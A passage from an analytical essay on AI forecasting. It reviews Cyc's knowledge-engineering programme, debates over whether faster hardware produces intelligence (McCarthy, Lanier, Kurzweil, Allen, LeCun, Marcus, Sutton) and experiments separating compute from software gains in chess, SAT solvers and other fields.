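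They conceded that a large enough constant could solve a problem if the required level of performance was fixed, such as beating all humans at chess or understanding spoken words in real time. Deep Blue confirmed the chess example ten years later. They expected researchers' ambitions to keep growing, so that the exponential cost would return. But human-level performance at any task is also a fixed target, so the concession may cover more than they intended. If the aim is to match people, the question is how large the constant has to be, which Moravec was trying to estimate.

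### Breadth, and two programs that ran out of ideas

Expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed badly on anything slightly outside their field. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. People cope better because they can fall back on weaker but more general knowledge when their expertise fails. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can turn it off and on, shake it, or think of it as plumbing and look for a leak.

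The Breadth Hypothesis is that acting intelligently in unexpected situations often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing analogies with distant subjects. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) gave the example of a doctor who thinks of an infection as an invading army and tries to contain it. Only somebody who knows about both medicine and war can draw this kind of analogy.

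Lenat's experience had persuaded him that programs could not learn this knowledge if they started with little. In the 1970s he wrote AM, which began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It produced hundreds of surprising results and then stopped finding new ones. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields. Lenat had expected a shortage of processor time to stop it, but he decided that it lacked the vast stock of everyday knowledge that people share.

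If he was right, this counts directly against the compute answer, because more hours on a faster machine would not have helped. But AM and Eurisko could equally have stopped because their methods of learning were poor. Other researchers could not test this, because they could not rebuild AM from its published description.

### The forecast

Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program learns quickly only once it knows a great deal, and that people would have to supply the first part by hand. Their programme had three stages:

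1. **Hand-coding.** People enter a large, broad body of knowledge at a roughly constant rate.
2. **Reading.** Once the program knows enough to understand text, it learns faster from books and databases than people can type.
3. **Discovery.** When it reaches the limits of human knowledge, it does its own research.

They measured knowledge in frames, records that each describe one concept and have slots for its properties. They thought that a useful collection would need fewer than a million frames, and would take about two centuries of one person's work, $50 million and a decade. Two of their estimates show where the million came from:

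30,000 encyclopedia articles × 30 frames each = 900,000

4 lasting memories an hour × 200,000 hours from birth to age 21 = 800,000

The agreement between these figures is weaker support than it looks, because the numbers of frames per article and memories per hour were both rough guesses. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that counting the brain's neurons and synapses gave much larger numbers, but said nobody knew how those related to memories. They proposed to settle the matter by building the collection.

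The reading stage might take another decade and end with "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". Lenat had started the hand-coding in 1984, so the reading stage would have ended in the early 2000s. They did not estimate how long the discovery stage would take. They predicted that people and machines working together would surpass the unaided human, which is a weaker claim than superhuman AI because people would still do part of the work.

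They claimed "overwhelming evidence" for the Knowledge Principle, but only suggestive evidence that anyone could complete the programme before 2000. In the profile *Doug Lenat*, Lenat spoke of taking "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works". If those were his odds for the project, its failure would not have surprised him.

### McCarthy's letter and Smith's critique

McCarthy read a draft of the paper and wrote to both men in June 1987. He praised it but said researchers had always accepted the need for knowledge of a particular field, so they must be claiming something stronger. He doubted that they could keep adding knowledge to a program without changing its foundations. Mycin did not represent events happening in time or the fact that bacteria are organisms. McCarthy asked whether more rules could fix this or somebody would have to rewrite the program, and whether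 everything would then need rewriting every five years. He guessed that Mycin needed a new foundation but that its rules could move to it more or less intact.

He also gave the example of a system that has one frame about horses and another about children's parties, but nothing that connects them. If somebody proposes giving the children horse rides at a birthday party, the system has to work out whether the horse suits the children's ages, what to do about the frightened ones, and whether the others should watch while each takes a turn. McCarthy thought that combining facts from separate frames required logic or something equivalent, which the draft did not discuss.

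The project's later history supports McCarthy, who had predicted that its foundation would change. Lenat and Marcus (2023) recalled in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that the project began with frames and if-then rules, but that over the first several years the team realised it needed a language as expressive as English. By the late 1980s the team was writing its knowledge in a formal logic, so the change took about five years.

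The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a more basic criticism in 1991. He argued that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from broad intuitions about intelligence to detailed engineering plans without a theory of representation to connect them. He also thought that a symbol's meaning depends partly on what its user does with it in the world. On that view, a machine that only stores statements lacks part of their meaning, however many it stores.

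Lenat and Feigenbaum had accepted that their principle might not apply to perception and movement. They planned only to describe seeing and moving in enough detail for the program to reason about people doing them, which would help it follow a story about a cook but not enable it to cook. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus granted that perhaps even English cannot express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Some knowledge may therefore be impossible to write down as statements, which supports part of Smith's case.

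### How Cyc worked

Lenat's project was called Cyc, from "encyclopedia". It began at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and moved in the 1990s to a company called Cycorp. The project's staff read encyclopedia articles and other texts, but they mostly wrote down the knowledge that each author assumed the reader already had.

Lenat and Marcus give the example of a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn while "its head" was still wet. Readers know that the head belongs to the horse, and that "its roof" would belong to the barn. From this pair, a staff member would note that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the most general version that was still usually true, such as that animals have heads. A general rule could save a lot of typing. Stating separately that each of 10,000 common kinds of living thing differs from every other would take about 100 million rules,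 which the team replaced with one rule that used the biological classification of species.

Cyc could then combine its rules. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc is asked whether the person is smiling. Cyc has rules stating that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and that happy people smile. From these rules Cyc can conclude that the person is probably smiling, and it can print each step of the argument. The argument is strong, but it isn't a proof, because the rules are only usually true.

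Cyc had serious trouble drawing such conclusions quickly. A general program called a theorem prover could in theory apply all the rules, but it was so slow that more than a million consecutive queries that reached it ran out of time, and the team switched it off in about 2013. By then Cyc depended on specialised reasoning modules, which grew in number from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100 by 2023. One of them stores chains of locations in advance, so it can confirm in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way.

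These modules are mixed evidence on whether intelligence requires an unknown control structure. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often turned the answer into a new module. That fits the claim that control strategies are knowledge. But Lenat and Feigenbaum had also claimed that a standard evaluator could apply those strategies, whereas the team had to build more than a thousand special evaluators.

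### Cyc's record

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the Cyc project had taken 100 person-years of work and contained about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten rules. After 11 years, that was half the planned effort and about a tenth of the planned number of concepts. By 2017 Cyc had about 1.5 million terms, more than the million frames that were supposed to be enough.

In the essay *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu put the total cost at $200 million for about 30 million rules. The table compares the 1987 plan for hand-coding with the record up to 2023:

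| | Planned in 1987 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | about $200 million |
| Time | about 10 years | about 40 years, still unfinished |

Building Cyc took 2,000 person-years, compared with the 3,000 that Turing had imagined for his sixty programmers. Hiring more people would probably not have made it much quicker, since Lenat and Marcus report that total output usually fell when Cycorp experimented with larger teams. New staff added layers of management, and their entries fitted together less well.

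Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cycorp was working with banks and financial firms. Cyc flagged one possible case of insider dealing because an organisation chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. In a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for causal chains that could explain links between genetic mutations and diseases. One chain of about ten steps led from a mutation to early osteoporosis and also predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in patients' records.

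These applications show that a large body of rules can be useful, but not that Cyc's usefulness came from its breadth. For each new customer, Cycorp's staff interviewed specialists and read the customer's documents, much as the builders of ordinary expert systems did. Cycorp never tested Cyc on public benchmarks, and Liu found no evidence of general intelligence in it. The company's secrecy made the system harder to assess.

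There is also no public evidence that Cyc ever reached the reading stage. Software sped up its staff's work, but in 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described people checking every rule by hand before it was added. They admitted that Cyc's grasp of English was often inadequate and certainly worse than ChatGPT's. Lenat had repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon begin to learn from text by itself, but *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes Liu's conclusion that the breakthrough "never came".

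### The defence of 2023

Shortly before he died, Lenat wrote his 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI. They argued that a trustworthy AI would need explicit knowledge and reasoning that people could check step by step, both of which Cyc already had, though they did not claim that Cyc was close to general intelligence. They wrote that language models produced plausible text that was often wrong. ChatGPT had told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

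That mistake shows that one 2023 model reasoned unreliably, but it does not show that later models must. The two also argued more generally that people rarely write down what everyone knows. Almost nobody has written that people believe cats can breathe, so a model that learns from text might never learn it. But text can convey a fact without stating it. A story about a vet listening to a cat's breathing makes sense only if the people in it believe that cats breathe.

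Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with a language model. Cyc could check the model's answers and supply reasons for them, while the model translated ordinary sentences into Cyc's logic, which would finally give Cyc a way to learn by reading. When the team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked nearly right, but in it the date was touching the object. Lenat and Marcus still thought it might take less work for Cyc to correct such attempts than to translate English by itself.

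### What Cyc's failure counts against

Cyc's record counts most heavily against the estimate that a million frames would let a program start learning by reading. Cyc passed that number, and people kept writing its rules. The true number may be far higher, or the most important knowledge may be the kind that nobody can write down as rules, as Smith's argument suggests. Cyc may also have had enough knowledge but lacked a good way to learn more, which would support the architecture camp. Cyc's record is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because its builders never varied the knowledge and the learning method separately. Stephen Wolfram, who also builds software for representing knowledge, blamed the form of the knowledge. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need for frameworks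 beyond logic alone.

The Knowledge Principle has held up better, because it concerns what makes a system competent, not how it gets its knowledge. Dendral and the expert systems still support it for narrow fields, and nothing in Cyc's record suggests that a system could do well while knowing little. Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong about how machines would get broad knowledge. They thought learning could not supply the first large stock of knowledge, and they listed "If only our neural net were big enough" as an example of the field's wishful thinking. Large neural networks have since learned a great deal from text that nobody had turned into rules.

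If machines can acquire knowledge by training on more data with more compute, the Knowledge Principle and Moravec's forecast could both be right. The principle would explain why these machines perform well, and the price of compute would largely determine when somebody could build them. Lenat and Feigenbaum derived their date from how fast people could type in a million frames, so it has no basis once people stop supplying the knowledge by hand.

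## The objection that fast hardware does not produce intelligent action

Large neural networks have weakened the claim that people must enter a machine's knowledge by hand. An older objection is that a machine can be fast and well informed and still act stupidly. Critics have argued that known methods would fail at any speed, that software improves too slowly, that nobody has explained why speed should produce intelligence, and that present systems lack particular parts. Different evidence counts against each argument.

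### Whether the known ideas need only more speed

Moravec claimed in 1976 that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. McCarthy called this "simply false" in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, and used Moravec's own figures to suggest a test. A PDP-10 took about 160 seconds to apply one operation to a million-point picture, and Moravec thought that seeing took about a thousand operations per picture:

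160 seconds × 1,000 = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The KL-10, a faster model, would need only about nine hours. If a brute-force program for vision existed, Moravec could run it overnight and show people its results for one picture.

The test works because a slow computer with enough memory gives the same answer as a fast one, only later. Moravec had no such program to run, but he could have replied that nine hours a picture is too slow for researchers trying to find one. A researcher who needed 10,000 attempts would wait ten years on the KL-10 and four days on a machine a thousand times faster. Researchers would therefore need the extra speed to find the program, even though it might not be needed to run the finished version. That fits McCarthy's concession that the shortest path to AI may well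 include Moravec's million-fold increase in power.

McCarthy doubted that the ideas of 1976 would be enough even with a billion times the power. Researchers can now test this. A billion PDP-10s would perform just under 10¹⁵ instructions a second, about as many operations as ten V100 chips, which together cost $100,000 in 2020. A chess program from 1976 would play far better at that speed, since Deep Blue won largely by searching more positions, but Mycin would only give the same advice about infections faster.

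An old method that failed on slow computers and then succeeded on fast ones with little redesign would count against McCarthy's argument. Neural networks come close to being such a case. By 1986 many researchers knew how to train a network with several layers by working backwards from each error to adjust its connections. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used essentially that method, with two graphics processors and 1.2 million labelled photographs, and easily won a contest in naming the objects in pictures. But more than speed had changed, since they had refined the network and nobody in 1986 had such a collection of photographs. McCarthy could also have said that hardly anyone in AI knew the training method in 1976.

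He had rejected Moravec's argument that neural networks were promising because animals have them. Animal minds evolved, he wrote, and "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution." The criticism was fair, but neural networks turned out to make the best use of more computing power.

McCarthy also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. Nobody has found a program that comes near this. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and does about two operations with each of them for every word or piece of a word it produces. A PDP-10 would need more than four days for each one, even if it had room for the parameters. This estimate already assumes that the PDP-10 wastes no operations, so it can't be reduced by removing the kind of inefficiency that IEEE Spectrum's *Software Engineering Can Save Us From the End of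 Moore's Law* describes, which built up because programmers took shortcuts for years while faster chips sped up their code. McCarthy could therefore be right only if a much smaller program can be just as capable. The compute needed for a given result has fallen steadily, which gives his claim some support, but nobody knows how far it can fall.

### The Fifth Generation and the mouse

Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, cited Japan's Fifth Generation project in the 1998 debate over Moravec's paper. The project was a ten-year government programme, begun in 1982, to build parallel computers for logical reasoning. Duch recalled that it had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, and that "not much came out of it".

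Duch considered speed necessary but thought an intelligent machine also needed the right structure. Researchers still had to find ways to represent complex knowledge, time and space. They also had to give machines common sense, as Lenat was trying to do with Cyc, and work out how intelligence depends on behaviour and a body, as Brooks was trying to do at MIT with a humanoid robot called Cog. Duch thought searching a tree of moves was fairly simple in chess, harder in Go and harder still in everyday thinking.

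The Japanese project is weak evidence against Moravec, because its machines were slow by his standards. It aimed at up to a billion inferences a second, each taking very roughly 100 to 1,000 instructions. That is at most about a trillion instructions a second, a hundredth of his figure for the brain.

Moravec answered Duch by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, while he estimated that computers had been a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain. The comparison is a good reason to think that size matters, which Duch had not denied, but it gives no reason to think that size is enough. A sperm whale's brain is about five times as heavy as a person's, yet the whale does not have human intelligence.

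The mouse is also a difficult case for Moravec's view. By his figures, matching a mouse takes 10¹¹ instructions a second, a thousandth of what one V100 performs. If speed had been the only obstacle, somebody could have built a machine well before 2020 that fends for itself as a mouse does, but nobody did. Moravec blamed a lack of investment for his other missed robot forecasts, and a defender could do the same here, but that explanation is less convincing when the hardware is cheap.

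### Whether software keeps up with hardware

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier accepted that hardware would keep improving. He described Moore's Law as computation becoming roughly twice as fast for a given cost every year and a half, and he thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But he said people did not write software much better as computers got faster, which he called the "Great Shame of computer science". He granted a few exceptions, such as speech recognition and translation.

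His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It took an hour in about 1990, but ten years later it had to run overnight on a far faster laptop. One reason is that doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. If indexing twice as many files takes four times the work, a computer twice as fast still takes twice as long. Another is that the parts of a computer improve at different rates, and the capacity of his disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them. Large programs also accumulate old code that fits badly with the new, and programmers in a hurry make this worse for those who work on the code later.

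Lanier called software "brittle" because it breaks before it bends. He saw no evidence that Moore's Law could overcome such problems without new intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he added that such achievements were not inevitably speeding up.

In his reply, *One Half of an Argument* (2001), Kurzweil told Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He thought programs responded slowly because users kept demanding more functions. In 1985, $5,000 bought speech recognition software that recognised 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, $50 bought software that recognised 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training. He also denied that complex software had to be brittle, citing the very reliable programs that landed aeroplanes.

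Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while processors' value for money doubled about every year. From 2001 to 2020, those rates would multiply productivity by about nine and value for money by about 500,000. His own figures therefore support Lanier's view that software was falling behind. But the productivity figure measures how quickly people write programs they already know how to design. Kurzweil expected the missing methods for producing intelligence to come from studying the brain, not from faster programming.

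Machine learning has since provided a way around much of Lanier's objection. Language models gain new abilities when developers give them more compute and data, without anyone writing those abilities by hand. Developers can train a larger model with much the same code as a smaller one. Kurzweil partly anticipated this in 2001, when he wrote that self-organising methods such as neural networks could make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic.

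Lanier considered whether a neural network running on an ordinary operating system might grow until it had a moment of insight. He thought this unlikely because, in every example he knew, the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs quickly become resistant to drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Language models are a counterexample, since they acquired many new abilities within a few years while the operating systems they run on changed little. His point about growing workloads still holds for training, but forecasts based on scaling laws already allow for it.

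### The complexity brake

In a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's prediction that a singularity, a period of extremely rapid change driven by superhuman AI, would occur by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their reasoning. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely by 2045.

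Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they usually need to go further. Progress in understanding the brain should therefore become harder, even if instruments improve exponentially. They also doubted that scans would be enough. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared a map of the brain to a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which would not by itself enable anyone to simulate flight. The case of the worm, whose wiring map was finished long ago, supports this doubt.

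In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. The book called understanding the software of intelligence "even more critical" than hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil's main answer to the complexity brake was that the brain repeats the same structures many times, so researchers do not have to understand every circuit separately.

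He also denied that software improves slowly. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But the problem had an exact definition, so researchers could check every improvement, and nobody had an equally clear definition of intelligence.

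The complexity brake matters less because people have, to a large extent, built capable software without understanding human thought. Developers trained language models without a theory of cognition and still cannot explain much of what happens inside them. Allen and Greaves underestimated the third route, creating something from scratch. They may still be right to doubt that human-level AI will arrive by 2045, but they would need a different reason.

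### The missing step from speed to intelligence

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, raised a more basic objection in *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*. Forecasters compare a computer's speed or memory with a brain's, but very rarely explain why matching the brain would suddenly produce an AI. A warehouse can have as much floor space as a hospital without being able to treat patients. Forecasters likewise have to explain what will turn a computer with enough speed or memory into an AI, and when.

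One reader of the post defended the importance of hardware by arguing that if computers had stayed at the level of the 1970s, the best programs for human-level AI might well have been too slow to use or even to experiment with. This supports the claim that fast hardware is necessary, which Armstrong had not disputed.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) later proposed a way to examine such forecasts in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They distinguish causal models, which explain why an outcome follows, from non-causal ones, which extend a trend, and they count Moore's Law as a very successful non-causal model. To test a non-causal model, they imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the trend would still have held. Moore's Law does well on this test because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it as long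 as technological civilisation survived, though it may also require a free market.

A forecast of AI based only on Moore's Law is weak because it assumes that the necessary data and research will arrive when needed. If chips had improved at the same rate but people had never put trillions of words on the internet, or researchers had abandoned neural networks for good in the 1990s, language models would probably have come later or not at all.

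Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, warned about a related mistake in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and then believed that they understood something. He suggested using a meaningless name such as G0034 instead and seeing whether the program still seemed intelligent. The phrase "human-equivalent hardware" can mislead in the same way, because it refers to the hardware's speed but suggests that the machine has human abilities.

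Thirty years later, McDermott responded to Kurzweil's book in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), objecting to the idea that AI would bring about a singularity by repeatedly improving itself. Goertzel (2007), in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, found McDermott's objections unconvincing. But he described Kurzweil's route through brain emulation as only one of several plausible scenarios, and proposed his own, in which AIs unlike humans reach human level first, by operating in virtual worlds. If several routes are plausible and none has a timetable, we cannot use an estimate of the brain's speed to predict when AI will reach human level.

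Armstrong's complaint is fair to Eder, who gave a date for matching the brain's power but no account of the software. It is less fair to Kurzweil, who said where he expected the software to come from and allowed ten more years for it. Armstrong and his colleagues also had volunteers check Kurzweil's technology predictions and found them surprisingly good, although Kurzweil had judged his own accuracy badly.

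A measured effect of compute on ability would link fast hardware to intelligent action. Scaling laws measure this effect for one quantity, a model's error on new text. Deliberately varying compute gives much better evidence than observing that AI and computers improved over the same decades. To establish the effect for goal-directed action, researchers would need to take models that differ only in compute and correctly predict, before testing them, how long a project each could complete.

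### The parts that action may need

Some critics specify what intelligent action requires besides fast hardware: a goal, a model of the world, planning, learning during the task, and a body. Two people moving a sofa through a narrow doorway use all five. They want to get it into the room undamaged. They foresee that it will jam if they carry it flat, so they plan to stand it on end and turn it. When it scrapes the wall, they change their grip, and they handle the next doorway better. Through their bodies, they feel how heavy the sofa is and when it starts to slip.

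Yann LeCun, who helped invent the convolutional network and was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the world model and planning first. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a design in which one part of the system estimates the present state of the world, another predicts what each possible action would do, and a third scores the results. In simplified form:

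next state = f(present state, action)

total cost = C(state 1) + C(state 2) + … + C(state T)

The system tries out sequences of actions on its model, keeps the one with the lowest total cost, carries out the first action, and then observes the new state and replans. The hard part is learning f. LeCun wants the system to predict an abstract description of the next image rather than every pixel, so that it can leave out details nobody can foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

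In 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta tested this approach with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot arm recordings. The model could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, and the arms picked up objects and put them down. These tasks are short, so the results support the method more than the claim that it leads to general intelligence. LeCun then left Meta to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models.

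He has also argued that language models must fail at long answers, because each word carries a small chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, and the risk builds up with length. This assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but models can now notice errors in their working and go back to fix them. The long, correct proofs and programs that models have written are direct evidence against this argument, but not against his other claim, that a system trained on text learns too little about the physical world. That claim would be in doubt if a system built mainly on a language model could reliably do unfamiliar housework without a separately trained world model.

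Marcus thinks the missing part is explicit structure. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he called for systems that combine learning with symbols, stored knowledge, reasoning and models of the situation at hand. He often cites the fact that language models sometimes make illegal chess moves, even though their training data includes the rules and a great many games. He infers that they do not reliably track where the pieces are.

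Kenneth Li and colleagues found evidence in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) that a network can learn such a record without anyone building it in. They trained a small model of the type used for language on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They could read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error of about 2 per cent in the best case. When they altered that activity to change a piece, the model's moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. This counts against the view that designers must always supply a world model. Marcus can reply that a model of a 64-square board is far simpler than a model of a kitchen, and that his chess examples involve models that had much more training.

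In December 2024, Marcus also made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Even if Brundage wins, the two sides could disagree about why AI succeeded. If a language model does a task by running programs or checking its proofs with formal logic, Marcus can say that symbolic methods were essential, while others can say that the model learned to use a tool.

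Although Sutton is the best-known defender of relying on compute, he argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to imitate people instead of learning what happens when they act. In his view, predicting the next word is not a real goal because it does not change the world, and a model in ordinary use gets no feedback on whether its prediction was right. When Patel pointed to models that learn by trial and error to solve mathematical problems, Sutton answered that mathematics is different from learning how the physical world behaves.

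He also thinks that a proper agent would keep learning throughout its life. He and his colleagues showed in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) that the usual methods are bad at this. They trained a standard network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. It got about 89 per cent right on an early task but only 77 per cent on the two-thousandth, because training had gradually made it worse at learning. Regularly resetting a few of its least useful units largely prevented the decline, so the remedy was a small change to the training method rather than a new kind of machine.

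Sutton has outlined OaK, a design for an agent that sets itself smaller problems, learns to solve them, and uses what it has learned to plan. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which depend on what people have written. He would see this as another case of the bitter lesson, with human text as the built-in knowledge that helps at first and holds researchers back later. If a language model could join a company, learn the job from its own mistakes over several months, and keep improving without engineers retraining it, that would count against his view, because imitation would have been a good place to start.

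LeCun's plan also needs a lot of compute, since video contains far more data than text. One can therefore reject language models without rejecting the compute answer. Even if Sutton is right that methods using more computation will work best in the end, forecasters could get the date wrong by extrapolating from models he expects to be replaced.

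## How much past progress came from compute

Forecasts that extrapolate from compute assume that compute caused much of AI's past progress. This is hard to check because computers, methods and training data all improved over the same years. In chess, researchers can separate the causes by running old programs on new computers and slowing new programs down to the speed of old computers.

### Chess programs on old and new computers

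Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely through speed. Coding Horror's *Chess* lists search speeds for the machine and its predecessors, which rose from 50,000 positions a second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997, doubling about once a year.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how much computing power a better chess program would have needed to match Kasparov. He had Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs, and measured the results in Elo points, the standard rating of chess strength. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second, a speed that an ordinary 486 desktop computer from 1994 could deliver.

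Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS and found it plausible that Kasparov applied that much of his brainpower to chess. That is about 44,000 times Stockfish's 68 MIPS, which by the same reasoning would mean that Kasparov used less than a millionth of his brain. The computing power one program needs for a task is therefore a poor guide to how much the task requires.

The factor of 44,000 probably exaggerates the improvement in software. Moravec's conversion was rough, and Hippke gave Stockfish more memory than a computer from 1994 would have had. Deep Blue's strength is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning one match did not prove that it deserved a higher rating than Kasparov, and gives 2006 as the year a machine was first rated above the best human. Hippke estimates that modern software needs 100 to 1,000 times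 less computing power than older programs, which is equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage shrank on even slower computers, where no program could search far.

Hippke then tried the reverse experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much, so he compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, instead. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop computers became about eight times as fast.

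Running Stockfish 3 on a computer eight times as fast raised its rating by 189 points. That was 50 per cent of the gap between the two versions on one rating list and 30 per cent on another, so software accounted for the remaining 50 to 70 per cent. Hippke tested only games lasting 30 seconds or less, and the proportions might differ in slower ones.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had asked for the reverse experiment because he suspected that some progress came from hardware and software in combination. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he proposed running an old and a new program on both old and new computers. Suppose the new program could match the old one with a hundredth of the old computer's power, but the old program needed 10,000 times the new computer's power to match the new one. Software would then have improved a hundredfold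 for the old computer and 10,000-fold for the new one. The extra factor of 100 would come from programmers adapting their methods to bigger computers, and those adaptations would have been useless without the bigger computers. Hippke's two experiments used different programs from different years, so they do not measure this factor.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment on SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a long logical formula true. Fichte's team ran solvers from 2019 on a computer from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on a computer from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software were worth about as much as two decades of better hardware.

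### Five fields and their computers

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied the effect of compute in five fields. They collected records of each system's performance and computing power, then fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. The last column below shows how much of the variation in performance the line explained.

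| Field | Improvement with ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasting | temperature error about 0.3 to 0.4°F smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same improvement as the last, so steady progress required computing power to grow exponentially.

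The evidence is weaker for some fields than for others. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate the computing power used. The oil figure covers only BP, because the researchers excluded three other companies whose data were too sparse or implausible. They also removed the downward trend that comes from companies drilling the easiest sites first.

Even the 88 per cent for chess does not mean that compute caused that much of the improvement. If software and hardware both improve steadily over the same decades, ratings will closely follow computing power even if software causes half the gain. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures implicitly include changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. They base their causal claim on experiments within each field. A weather service, for instance, can let a model run for two hours instead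 of one and see whether the forecast improves. Such experiments show that more compute helps, but not how much of the historical improvement it caused.

For chess, their data allow a better estimate. Deep Blue's designers expected 200 Elo points from making a machine ten times as fast. From 1957 to 2019, the computing power used by chess programs grew by 38 per cent a year, while their ratings rose by 37.6 points a year:

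log₁₀(1.38) × 200 ≈ 28 points a year from compute

28 ÷ 37.6 ≈ 74 per cent

The estimate of about three-quarters is rough, because it assumes that a tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points throughout six decades. In the discussion under Christiano's proposal, Hippke estimated that doubling a computer's speed added about 300 points on very slow machines and 30 on very fast ones. The estimate is still compatible with his finding for 2013 to 2021, because the two cover different periods and Stockfish improved unusually quickly. Compute's share of progress depends on the years chosen as well as on the field.

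The lower figure for Go fits this interpretation. In 2006 a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, greatly improved Go programs. Such a method can raise performance without a matching rise in computing power, which weakens the relationship between the two.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers can't easily rerun the history of language models, so they estimate how much methods have improved by how much less training compute newer models need to reach the same result. If a model from one year needs 90 units of compute and a model from the next year needs 30, efficiency has tripled.

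Ho and colleagues applied this idea in 2024 to more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They began with a scaling law and let its two quantities, the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D, become more effective over time:

effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

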